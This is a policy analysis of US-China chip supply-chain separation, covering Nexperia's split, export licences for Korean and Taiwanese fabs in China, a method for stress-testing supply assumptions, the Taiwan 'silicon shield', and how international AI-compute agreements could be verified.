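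For the H200, the evidence points to withdrawal. Beijing still kept out most of the chips BIS had licensed after Washington granted the concession. Limiting purchases would also give Beijing little leverage over Nvidia at present. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company's sales forecast includes no licensed H200-generation chips for China, so investors already assume this revenue is gone.

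A complete break would harm China more than the United States. Huawei can replace only a small part of what Nvidia makes, so a ban on buying Nvidia's chips would hurt Chinese model training for years. That is probably why Beijing rations H200s instead of refusing them all.

### Mature chips

The US side depends on China for mature chips, and the dependence is growing. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce estimated that Chinese foundries had 31% of the world's mature-node capacity in 2023 and would have 39% by 2027. These shares somewhat overstate foreign buyers' exposure, because much of the output goes to Chinese customers. But they leave out packaging, which a company may do in China even if it makes its wafers in Europe.

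Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, many of which cost a few cents. It made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packaged and tested them. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, about 70% of its shipments came from that plant. Nexperia's owner is Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024.

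#### How Nexperia broke in two

The American affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. On 30 September the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. At almost the same time, a court in Amsterdam restricted Wingtech's control of Nexperia and suspended Wingtech's founder as Nexperia's chief executive.

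China answered on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese operations to export finished chips. Carmakers soon ran short because their parts suppliers had approved particular chips for particular circuits and could not easily switch to another maker. In late October, Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. Around the same time, Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit had failed to pay for them. China's export ban came about three weeks before the wafer stoppage, though Chinese state media call the dispute a Dutch wafer ban.

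The governments then backed down. After the summit in South Korea, China began to exempt chips for civilian use from its export ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The ban had been effective leverage, and Beijing eased it within about five weeks.

Nexperia stayed split, and each half lacked what the other had. The court's restrictions on Wingtech remained in force, and wafer shipments did not resume.

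Nexperia's Chinese half needed wafers. In *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, Zhang (2026) reports its top executive's claim that it began mass production on 300-millimetre wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff. The executive was speaking at a product launch, and carmakers may not have approved the new chips yet. Still, the timeline is plausible because the parts are simple and Chinese fabs had the capacity.

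The European half needed packaging. If its plants outside Dongguan had supplied the other 30% of shipments, they would have had to more than triple their output to replace Dongguan's. Building and equipping the extra capacity takes at least a year, and customers then have to test the chips.

The split has badly hurt Wingtech's finances. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports a net loss of 406 million yuan for the first half of 2026, after a profit of 474 million a year earlier. Revenue fell by 94%, but much of the drop is probably an accounting effect, since a parent company normally stops counting the sales of a subsidiary it no longer controls.

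Attempts to reunite Nexperia's two halves have failed so far. *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed in July to encourage the companies to settle. By September a Chinese court had frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of assets held by Nexperia and an affiliate, including shares in Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). In October Nexperia said it had received no substantive answer to its requests for those subsidiaries' financial data (Evertiq, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*, 2026).

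The separation may still become permanent. The officials the Dutch court appointed to oversee Nexperia are looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations, but Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that they deny planning to divide the company.

### Whether dependence restrains the two governments

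Some argue that each government needs too much from the other to risk a break, and the events of autumn 2025 support this view. Within six weeks, Washington and Beijing each introduced a sweeping new rule, saw how the other could retaliate, and suspended their own rule. Both renewed the truce a year later.

But the restraint has applied mainly to new measures. Each government suspended an escalation but kept its earlier controls, including the American controls on advanced tools and the Chinese licences for seven rare earths.

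The opposing view is that dependence gives both governments a reason to split their supply chains, because each has now experienced a cutoff. China tells fabs to buy Chinese tools, and Samsung and SK Hynix are looking for ways to rely less on China for materials. Nexperia's two halves are the most complete example, since they kept building separate supply chains after the governments had ended their dispute.

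Both views can be right, but over different periods. Nobody can build a rare earth refinery or an immersion scanner in the months that a trade crisis lasts, so both governments have reason to compromise. Over five or ten years they can build substitutes, and every crisis makes the investment easier to justify. Forecasts should therefore give more weight to restraint for 2027 and to separation for 2032.

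Substitutes can also weaken each side's restraint while they are still being developed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a Chinese ban on magnets would stop allied toolmakers for 12 months if Beijing imposed it now, but for only two months in 2030, after new refineries open. Beijing would then have a reason to use the threat early or to delay the refineries. Washington has a similar incentive with immersion scanners, which will give it less leverage once Aishengna or another Chinese company can supply them in volume.

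If Washington lets the affiliates rule return on 10 January 2027, Beijing can bring back its October 2025 rules immediately and hold the ban on gallium and germanium in reserve for later that month.

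## Testing whether a supply assumption still holds

Few supply plans mention the permissions they depend on. A company budgeting for memory chips in 2027 writes down a quantity and a price, but probably not the 31 December expiry of the factory's American licence. To test its supply assumption, the company has to find such conditions, work out how far each can change before the plan fails, and choose a response early enough to carry it out.

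### The procedure

A supply assumption needs a quantity, a source and a date to be testable, so "memory will be available" is too vague. A hypothetical cloud company could test the assumption that SK Hynix's plant in Dalian, in north-eastern China, will make the flash memory for 100,000 drives a quarter until the end of 2027.

The company then lists every permission, part and supplier the memory needs, working back from the finished drive to the tools and materials. The eight layers used to define a full split can serve as a checklist. The company also marks the items that will end unless somebody acts, such as a yearly licence, which expires even if no official wants it to. Trade that needs no licence continues until a government stops it.

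Each item also needs a threshold, the point at which the company stops relying on it. For a licence, the threshold is a date:

latest date to act = date supply runs out − time needed to switch

Suppose the plant's licence lapses on 31 December, its stock of American parts lasts two months, and the company holds enough drives for another three. The company then runs out of drives at the end of May. If testing another supplier's memory takes four months, it must start by the end of January.

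The last steps are to choose an indicator that would show the threshold has been crossed and to decide how to respond if so. The thresholds and responses below are illustrations.

| What the memory needs | Can it lapse? | Threshold | Indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tools, parts and consumables | Yes, every 31 December | No licence for 2027 by 31 January | Statements by SK Hynix or BIS | Order half the drives from a plant in South Korea |
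| Servicing of Dutch and Japanese tools | Only if governments change the rules | A rule that covers foreign-owned fabs | Dutch and Japanese official notices | Ask how long the plant can run without visits |
| Chinese permission to export the memory | None needed now | Any new licence requirement | Commerce ministry notices | Raise stocks from three months to six |
| Enough output from the plant | No | Deliveries 15% below the original figure | Quarterly deliveries | Sign a second supplier |

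It is better to agree on the responses before anything goes wrong. In late January a missing licence will look like an ordinary delay, and the planners will have reasons to wait another month.

### How supply stops without a crisis

A plan can lose its supply without a war, blockade or embargo. A waiver can expire, as the first US permission for SK Hynix's Chinese fabs would have done after a year if BIS had not replaced it. BIS can leave an application unanswered, and some exporters have waited more than a year for a decision. Suppliers can stop servicing installed tools, as they did at YMTC in 2022.

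The buyer's own government may also object. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a filing for American investors, reports that in May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review. The regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. A forecaster watching only Washington would have missed this. Similarly, approvals of the H200 gave little indication of whether Beijing would let the chips in.

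Chinese and non-Chinese chip designs and software can diverge more slowly. According to Miller Chevalier, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. Developers outside China therefore have little reason to write software for Ascend, while Chinese officials have told companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. After several years, a company might be free to buy either kind of chip but unable to move its programs from one to the other in time.

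Memory designs could also diverge if China's draft controls cut Samsung and SK Hynix off from YMTC's wafer-bonding technology. Finished chips and drives are not on the draft list, so a buyer would see no interruption at first (Downing, 2026, *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*).

### Five renewals a year

A plan that depends on several permissions can be risky even if each one is likely to be renewed. Suppose a plan needs five permissions, and each comes up for renewal once a year with a 90% chance of success. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for one year and 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, for three years. If the five are always renewed or refused together, the chance is 90% for one year and 73% for three.

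Most real cases fall between these two extremes. The middle row of the table assumes a 5% chance each year of a quarrel that ends all five permissions. In a year without a quarrel, each permission has a 94.7% chance of renewal, so its overall chance of renewal is still 90%.

| How the renewals are linked | All hold for one year | All hold for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59% | 21% |
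| Partly linked | 72% | 38% |
| Stand or fall together | 90% | 73% |

Five licences from BIS for the same fab probably belong near the bottom row, because one policy change could end them all. Permissions from different governments are less closely linked, but they are still not independent. Washington and Beijing suspended their autumn 2025 rules at about the same time, and both suspensions are set to end on 10 January 2027.

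The calculation gives the chance of no interruption, which is a stricter condition than many plans need. Lapsed permissions can return, as when BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and was licensing it by August. If a lapsed permission has a 50% chance of returning each year, the chance that five independent permissions are all in force in the third year is 43%, while the chance that none has lapsed by then is still 21%. The 43% may matter more to a company with enough stock to cover a gap.

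The 90% is a guess, and it could change after an election or a summit. The calculation also leaves out late decisions and substitutes. Most seriously, it treats renewal as a yes-or-no event, when a government can renew a permission but narrow it.

### The foreign-owned fabs in China

The US has narrowed the permissions that let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC supply their Chinese fabs. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. TSMC's Nanjing plant makes 16 nm and mature chips and brought in about 2.4% of the company's revenue, according to Aaj News' *US grants TSMC annual licence to import US chipmaking tools into China*.

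The October 2022 controls would have required American suppliers to get licences for many shipments to these fabs. BIS instead let SK Hynix and Samsung keep supplying their plants, for one year in SK Hynix's case. In October 2023 it made the two companies "validated end-users", a status that let suppliers ship approved types of goods without individual licences. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), BIS said it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting supply chains.

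The new status had no expiry date. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC called its version "a permanent authorization" but warned investors that the US government might still end it. In July 2025, SK Hynix told the market that its status had not changed, according to Hsiao in *SK Hynix reassures on China fabs with stable VEU status*.

BIS announced the end of the arrangement on 29 August. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS argued that the arrangement was unfair to American companies because no US-owned fab in China had the same privilege. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, called the decision selfish. Fortune (2025) reported within days that American officials had told TSMC it would lose its status too.

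BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) took effect on 31 December, without a public comment period. The companies had about four months' notice. SK Hynix says that when demand is high, a tool can take more than a year to arrive after it is ordered.

BIS said it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing fabs, but not what they needed to expand capacity or upgrade technology. It estimated that the change would produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year. The companies avoided most of that paperwork because BIS agreed to approve their needs annually. SK Hynix now submits a yearly plan for American equipment, and one licence covers the approved items. Cao (2025), in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*, quotes TSMC as saying that its suppliers need no individual licences either.

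A single yearly licence is convenient, but if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues it late, every shipment that depends on it has to wait. With a thousand separate applications, BIS might refuse or delay some while the rest went ahead. BIS says the licence requirement covers consumables as well as tools, so a long delay could affect current production as well as expansion.

| Period | American permission | Known limits |
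|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 – Oct 2023 | One year, without further licences | Ended after a year unless replaced |
| Oct 2023 – Dec 2025 | Standing authorisation | Approved types of goods |
| 2026 | Yearly licence | Approved equipment, with limits on quantity |
| 2027 | Not issued by 9 December 2026 | Under negotiation |

The Reuters story *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (AsiaOne, 2026) says the yearly licences allow "certain equipment and technology" up to set quantities. The exact quantities for 2026 do not appear to be public. BIS says it also controls the fabs' capacity and level of technology.

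The technology limit may be looser than BIS announced. In October 2026, Reuters' sources said Samsung and SK Hynix were modernising their Chinese fabs to make more advanced memory (Коммерсантъ, *Reuters*, 2026). Samsung confirmed its upgrade and said it was working closely with Washington. Either BIS allows some upgrades, or the companies are using tools that arrived earlier or need no American licence.

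BIS has been much firmer about expansion. SK Hynix wanted American tools to fill empty space at Dalian. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, had made getting them a condition of building a new flash memory plant in New York, which the extra Chinese output would help pay for. Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August and drafted several versions of the applications. In late October Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, repeated that Washington did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand fabs, but the department never formally refused. The Treasury would also have had to waive its limits on investment in China, and it was waiting for Commerce to decide.

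On 4 December Solidigm dropped the roughly $45 billion New York plan. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that the licences for Dalian had still not arrived. Flash memory prices had fallen in November, and one source said the weak market also contributed. Still, anyone counting on memory from New York had been relying on an American licence for a factory in China, and a list of the project's permissions would have included that licence.

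Samsung and SK Hynix need another US licence for 2027 just to keep their existing fabs in China supplied. *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026) reported on 9 December that Washington had not yet issued it. That is not yet a bad sign, because news of the 2026 licences came on 30 December 2025, one day before the old status ended, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. If January passes without a licence, concern will be more justified.

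The MATCH Act would probably not close these fabs. 홍 (2026), in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*, and 권 both report that the version in the defence bill keeps their exemption. According to 권, the exemption covers existing plants whose owners have their headquarters and ultimate parent outside China and other countries of concern. But it applies only to the act's new restrictions, so the companies would still need their yearly licences.

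A forecaster who asked each year only whether the fabs had permission would have recorded no failures from 2022 to 2026, even though the permission changed from a standing one to one that lasts twelve months and limits quantities. The longest waits for tools exceed twelve months, so a fab that orders a tool in March 2026 and receives it in May 2027 must commit before it knows whether the next year's licence will cover the delivery.

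### One pool of chips or two

Forecasts of AI progress often begin with the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that by 2030 a single training run could use the equivalent of about 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The estimate depended on growth in packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and the headline figure did not distinguish between American and Chinese developers.

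To serve as a supply assumption, the forecast has to specify who will use the chips, as in "In 2030 the leading developer in a given country will be able to use 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run." Splitting the global chip supply changes this figure little for an American developer, because the processors come mainly from TSMC and the memory from companies on the US side. Removing Chinese factories' output would lower it by less than 5%, which is small compared with the forecast's range, a factor of 20. With or without the split, the figure depends on TSMC's fabs in Taiwan continuing to run.

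For a Chinese developer limited to Chinese chips, the forecast run of 100 million H100-equivalents would shrink to 2–4.5 million. This estimate multiplies the forecast by Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's. The low end uses 2026, when Huawei's output would be about 2% of Nvidia's with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The high end uses Epoch AI's optimistic case, in which Huawei's output in 2030 is 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028. If Nvidia's output doubles in each of the two years between, that is 3–4.5% of Nvidia's output in 2030.

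If Chinese supply then doubled every year, it would reach the original figure in about five years, so a training run forecast for 2030 would happen in about 2035. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a Chinese developer could gather the same share of its country's chips as an American developer could, and it ignores differences in networking and software. But a five-year error would matter to anyone using the forecast to judge when a Chinese company could train a particular model.

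Chinese developers also use foreign chips, whose supply depends on permissions. The figures below add the sources of supply for 2026 one at a time, counting each H200-class chip as one H100.

| What Chinese developers can get | H100-equivalents in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei processors without foreign high-bandwidth memory | 500,000 |
| Also Huawei processors with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 880,000 |
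| Also every H200-class chip BIS had approved by May | 1.76 million |

The highest figure is three and a half times the lowest, but the combined output of Nvidia and Huawei, about 24 million H100-equivalents, changes by less than 2% because Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere. The pooled forecast could therefore be accurate even if a forecast for China based on it was badly wrong. Sales so far suggest the middle figure is closest, since Nvidia had delivered only a small part of what BIS approved before it stopped shipments in November.

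The two versions of the forecast also need different indicators. TSMC's packaging capacity and South Korean memory output are useful for the pooled forecast. A forecast for China needs CXMT's output of high-bandwidth memory, the number of licensed chips that reach the country, and whether Chinese companies can still rent computing power abroad. BIS's new licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies will apply in full from mid-February 2027, so that is a sensible time to check the forecast again.

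### Whether companies adapt in time

Gradual changes may do little harm if companies have time to adjust, and those with fabs in China have been adjusting for years. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix retreats from China, pivots to homegrown DRAM growth* describes SK Hynix expanding its fabs in South Korea. The company has announced plans to invest about $710 billion there over eight years, according to Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You*. TSMC said in its 2024 annual report that the expanded controls had not materially affected its results.

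Companies can also buy tools while they are still permitted to. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are raising spending on tools for their Chinese flash memory plants through 2027, even as future access to Western tools becomes less predictable. A fab that upgrades now could stay competitive for several years even if later licences are stricter.

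This is good evidence that large companies can survive the controls, but weaker evidence that a particular supply assumption will hold. If SK Hynix moves its growth from Wuxi to South Korea, a forecast of world DRAM output may be right while a forecast of DRAM made in China is wrong. Smaller companies without fabs in several countries cannot move production this way.

A backup supply may also depend on the same government as the original. TrendForce's *TSMC Dismisses Nanjing Risks as VEU Expires, Flags Global Advanced Capacity* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Roger Luo, TSMC's head in China, dismissed fears that the Nanjing plant's capacity would limit Chinese customers. The company pointed to its advanced capacity elsewhere. The November 2026 foundry rule then restricted Chinese customers' access to that capacity as well. A customer that treated the overseas fabs as its backup should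 have tested that assumption the same way it tested its reliance on Nanjing.

Leaving China is also slow and expensive. Culpium reports that SK Hynix has about a quarter of its staff in China, where it makes two kinds of memory and packages chips. SK Hynix recently denied that it planned to sell its stake in a packaging business in Chongqing. An expert quoted by 권 thought a company would struggle to get a fair price if it sold while American restrictions were limiting its Chinese business.

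A fab that stays open can still lose value gradually. SK Hynix has been moving its flash memory from 176 layers to 238 and 321. Other things being equal, a wafer with 321 layers would store about 1.8 times as much as one with 176. A fab that could never upgrade from 176 layers would still produce the same number of wafers each month, but it would need almost twice as many to match the storage capacity a newer fab produces. The fab might remain useful for years, but its memory could be too expensive for the buyer who had planned on it.

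Gradual change is also easy to miss if the buyer compares each year's figure only with the previous year's. Suppose deliveries fall by 8% a year and the buyer has decided to act when they fall by 15%. The year-on-year fall never reaches that threshold, even though deliveries are down by 34% after five years. The buyer would see the threshold crossed in the second year by comparing deliveries with the quantity in the original assumption.

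## Applying the test to Taiwan and to AI agreements

Arguments about war and arms control can also depend on assumptions about chip supply, though few of them specify a quantity, a source and a date. One argument is that China's need for Taiwanese chips helps deter an attack on the island. Another is that governments could count and limit AI computing because only a few companies make the chips and the chipmaking tools.

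### The silicon shield

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison argued that the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its supply of electronics, much as it had driven Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 to protect oil. Denny Roy, a researcher at the East-West Center, explains in Asia Times that this "silicon shield" now usually means that China would lose chips its economy needs if it attacked. Jason Hsu (2022), a former Taiwanese legislator, says that China's dependence has helped to protect Taiwan.

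The argument about China has three premises: that China depends on Taiwanese chips, that an attack would destroy or cut off that supply, and that Beijing would give the loss real weight when deciding whether to attack.

#### What China still buys

Roy estimates that China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan. Two other figures measure how much Taiwanese sellers depend on Chinese buyers. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, reports that China and Hong Kong took 30.9% of Taiwan's exports of integrated circuits and data processing units in 2025, down from an average of 57% in 2017–2022. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts China at 9% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and North America at 74%. These figures don't show that China depends less on Taiwan, because China's share can fall simply when American AI companies buy more. TSMC also sorts its revenue by the customer's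 headquarters, so a processor for an iPhone assembled in China counts as North American revenue.

Chinese designers lost most of their remaining access to TSMC's advanced wafers in November 2026, so Chinese AI companies would now lose few processors of their own design in an attack. But Chinese phone makers other than Huawei still buy advanced processors that TSMC makes for MediaTek and the American company Qualcomm. SMIC has too little advanced capacity to replace those processors soon, though Chinese foundries could replace mature chips from Taiwan more easily. The first premise is therefore weaker than it was, but still true.

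Beijing may weaken it further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, reports that Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop local companies from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC.

#### Invasion and quarantine

An invasion would almost certainly stop production at Taiwan's fabs, even if they survived the fighting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* points out that the fabs need continued access to American and allied technology, which Washington would presumably refuse.

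Pham and Scholten (2026) make the strongest case for deterrence in *The Chain of Peace*. A conqueror can pump captured oil, but a captured TSMC fab would still need Dutch lithography machines and Japanese photoresist. The study behind their article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), compares international crises and finds that production spread across many countries generally discourages escalation. It warns that moving production home could make conflict more likely. The argument is a good answer to the fear that China might invade to get the fabs, but a weaker reason to expect peace, because a government that wants Taiwan for other reasons may not mind if the fabs stand idle.

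China could also try to control Taiwan's trade without invading. The interview *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* describes a quarantine in which the Chinese coast guard inspects every ship leaving the port of Kaohsiung. The fabs would keep working, and China would decide which chips could leave. Since chips usually travel by air, China would have to control air freight as well. The allies could respond by withholding photoresist and tool servicing, but that would cut off their own chip supply. The second premise is therefore strong for an invasion but doubtful for a quarantine.

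#### Whether chips would matter to Beijing

Some analysts think chips were never decisive in Beijing's approach to Taiwan. Another Council on Foreign Relations article, which opposes plans to destroy TSMC's fabs in a war, says that Beijing would be just as determined to control Taiwan if the island were "a poor, agrarian society". The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors Are Secondary* (2022) also argues that a desire for chips is unlikely to be the main reason for an invasion.

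Roy offers two precedents. In the early 1980s many observers expected China to let Britain keep running Hong Kong because the colony made money for China, but Beijing took it back in 1997. In 1989 the Chinese government accepted sanctions and damage to its reputation when it crushed the Tiananmen protests. Hong Kong is the less convincing precedent, because China could recover the territory without a war and expected to keep its economy intact. Tiananmen shows that the Communist Party will accept heavy losses when it believes its rule is in danger. A formal declaration of independence by Taiwan might create such a danger, and the prospect of losing chips would then be unlikely to prevent an attack. Without such a crisis, that prospect could still be a reason to wait.

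China's expectations about future supply matter too. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade restrains leaders only while they expect it to continue. Each new American control gives China's leaders less reason to expect trade to continue. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) similarly treats export controls as a challenge to the belief that close trade ties produce stability.

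Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that once China has lost access to Taiwan's best chips, American reliance on those chips could become a reason for China to attack. Nvidia ships far more computing power than Huawei, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Stopping the island's fabs would therefore cut off most of the US side's new supply of computing power, while SMIC would keep producing until its imported scanners needed parts. The incentive would fade as TSMC expanded in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

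They also say that politics will remain Beijing's main consideration, and that the danger arises only if Chinese leaders believe they are falling irrevocably behind in AI. That belief looks less likely than it did in 2025, since the September article from the Council on Foreign Relations describes a narrowing gap of months. An attack would also slow the growth of the US lead without removing it, because American data centres would keep the chips they already had.

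How far the supply chains can separate before the shield argument fails depends on the chips in question. For AI processors designed in China, it failed in November 2026, unless BIS licenses many more orders. For chips in general, it will fail when Chinese fabs can replace the phone processors and other advanced chips that Chinese manufacturers buy from Taiwan, which is probably years away. Pham and Scholten's version would hold until China could run a captured TSMC fab with its own EUV machines, parts and photoresist, but by then China would have little need for the fab. If chips were never decisive, the degree of separation doesn't matter. Even most supporters of the shield argument treat chips as one deterrent among several, so the November rule alone should not change an estimate of the risk of war by much.

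### Counting chips for an AI agreement

Governments that agreed to limit AI would need to check that the others were complying. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for doing this. They conclude that inspectors would have to track new chips, find undeclared existing ones, and check how monitored data centres used theirs.

A narrow supply chain helps inspectors most with new chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML sells EUV machines. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors would need to watch fewer than 20 fabs.

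A foundry would have to record every AI chip it made, and the companies that tested, packaged and installed it would add to the record until the chip reached a registered data centre. Sellers would normally refuse to send chips anywhere else, and toolmakers would refuse to supply fabs that inspectors could not track. Those fabs would have to stop production.

Chips could also help to prove where they are. In one proposed method, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time this takes sets a maximum distance:

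distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

Public records already cover much of the world's supply of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. But the data centres Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the total. Compulsory sales records would be better than public records, at least for companies whose governments enforced the requirement.

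### What a separate Chinese supply removes

Washington can pressure Nvidia, TSMC and ASML but has much less power over Huawei. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that security features built into chips are hard to rely on if the supplier is not trusted.

| Part of the scheme | Chips from the US side | Huawei's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production counts | Governments can require TSMC and the memory makers to report | SMIC and CXMT report only if Beijing agrees |
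| Sales records | Nvidia and server makers name their buyers | Most sales stay inside China |
| Location checks | Nvidia or another American company holds the keys | Huawei holds the keys, so Washington may doubt the replies |
| Refusing tools to untracked fabs | ASML can stop sales and servicing | Works only while the fabs need foreign tools |

Some of the usual checks would also miss Chinese chip production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) includes a draft treaty with notes that suggest monitoring high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines, among other things. SMIC has no EUV machines, and many of Huawei's processors use no high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors would need to track immersion scanners too. ASML's engineers probably know better than anyone else outside China where those scanners are, so a ban on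 servicing them would deprive the US side of a useful source of information.

The damage from missing chips depends on how strict the agreement is. Suppose, as an illustration, that 5% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 went unrecorded. That would be 44,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them, but they cannot rule out hidden ones of up to 100,000. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the hidden chips averaged 40% of that rate, they would together perform

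44,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.76 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit the hidden chips would pass in 16 hours. Two of the other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which the chips would take nearly two years to reach. That would give informants and intelligence agencies time to find the site. Huawei's chips have been hard to use for training, so the real times would probably be longer.

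### Inspecting China's fabs by agreement

The best reply to these problems is that China's own supply chain is also narrow, depending mainly on SMIC and CXMT. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, because such a fab is too large and complex. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging supply chain but still consider monitoring chip production feasible.

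This is convincing for the physical task. Two narrow supply chains are not much harder to count than one if both governments let inspectors in.

Inspectors could not rely on wafer counts alone, because SMIC could understate its yield. At the middle estimate of SMIC's capacity, Huawei's share of the wafers would supply 3.1 million Ascend 950s a year at a 35% yield, or 4.4 million at 50%. If SMIC reported the lower yield and achieved the higher one, 1.3 million processors a year could go uncounted, assuming Huawei had enough memory and packaging to finish them. Inspectors could prevent this by counting working dies when SMIC or a packaging company tests them.

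They could also check data centres without trusting the chips. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record the traffic between chips or measure their power use, and say that some versions could be added to existing hardware. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no special equipment. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and they work only in data centres that inspectors know about. Finding other data centres still depends heavily on an accurate count of the chips.

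It is less clear how each government would check that the other was enforcing the rules, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze. The autumn 2026 talks have not reached that question. After the September summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios, but neither requires a country to declare its chips or open its fabs to inspection. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

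A scheme that relies only on the US side's companies has already failed for China. If Huawei's entire 2026 output ran at the rate assumed above, it could reach even the 10²⁷ limit in about 33 days. Such a scheme could still work for countries that buy all their AI chips from the US side, as long as Huawei exports few of its own chips.

An agreement with inspections could survive even a full split, but it would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw. AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a fab can keep making them for much longer. If China withdrew today, the allies could stop servicing its scanners and stop selling it photoresist. Once China can maintain and replace its own scanners and make its own photoresist, that threat will no longer work, and an agreement that depends on it will fail, even if SMIC's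 chips are still several generations behind TSMC's.
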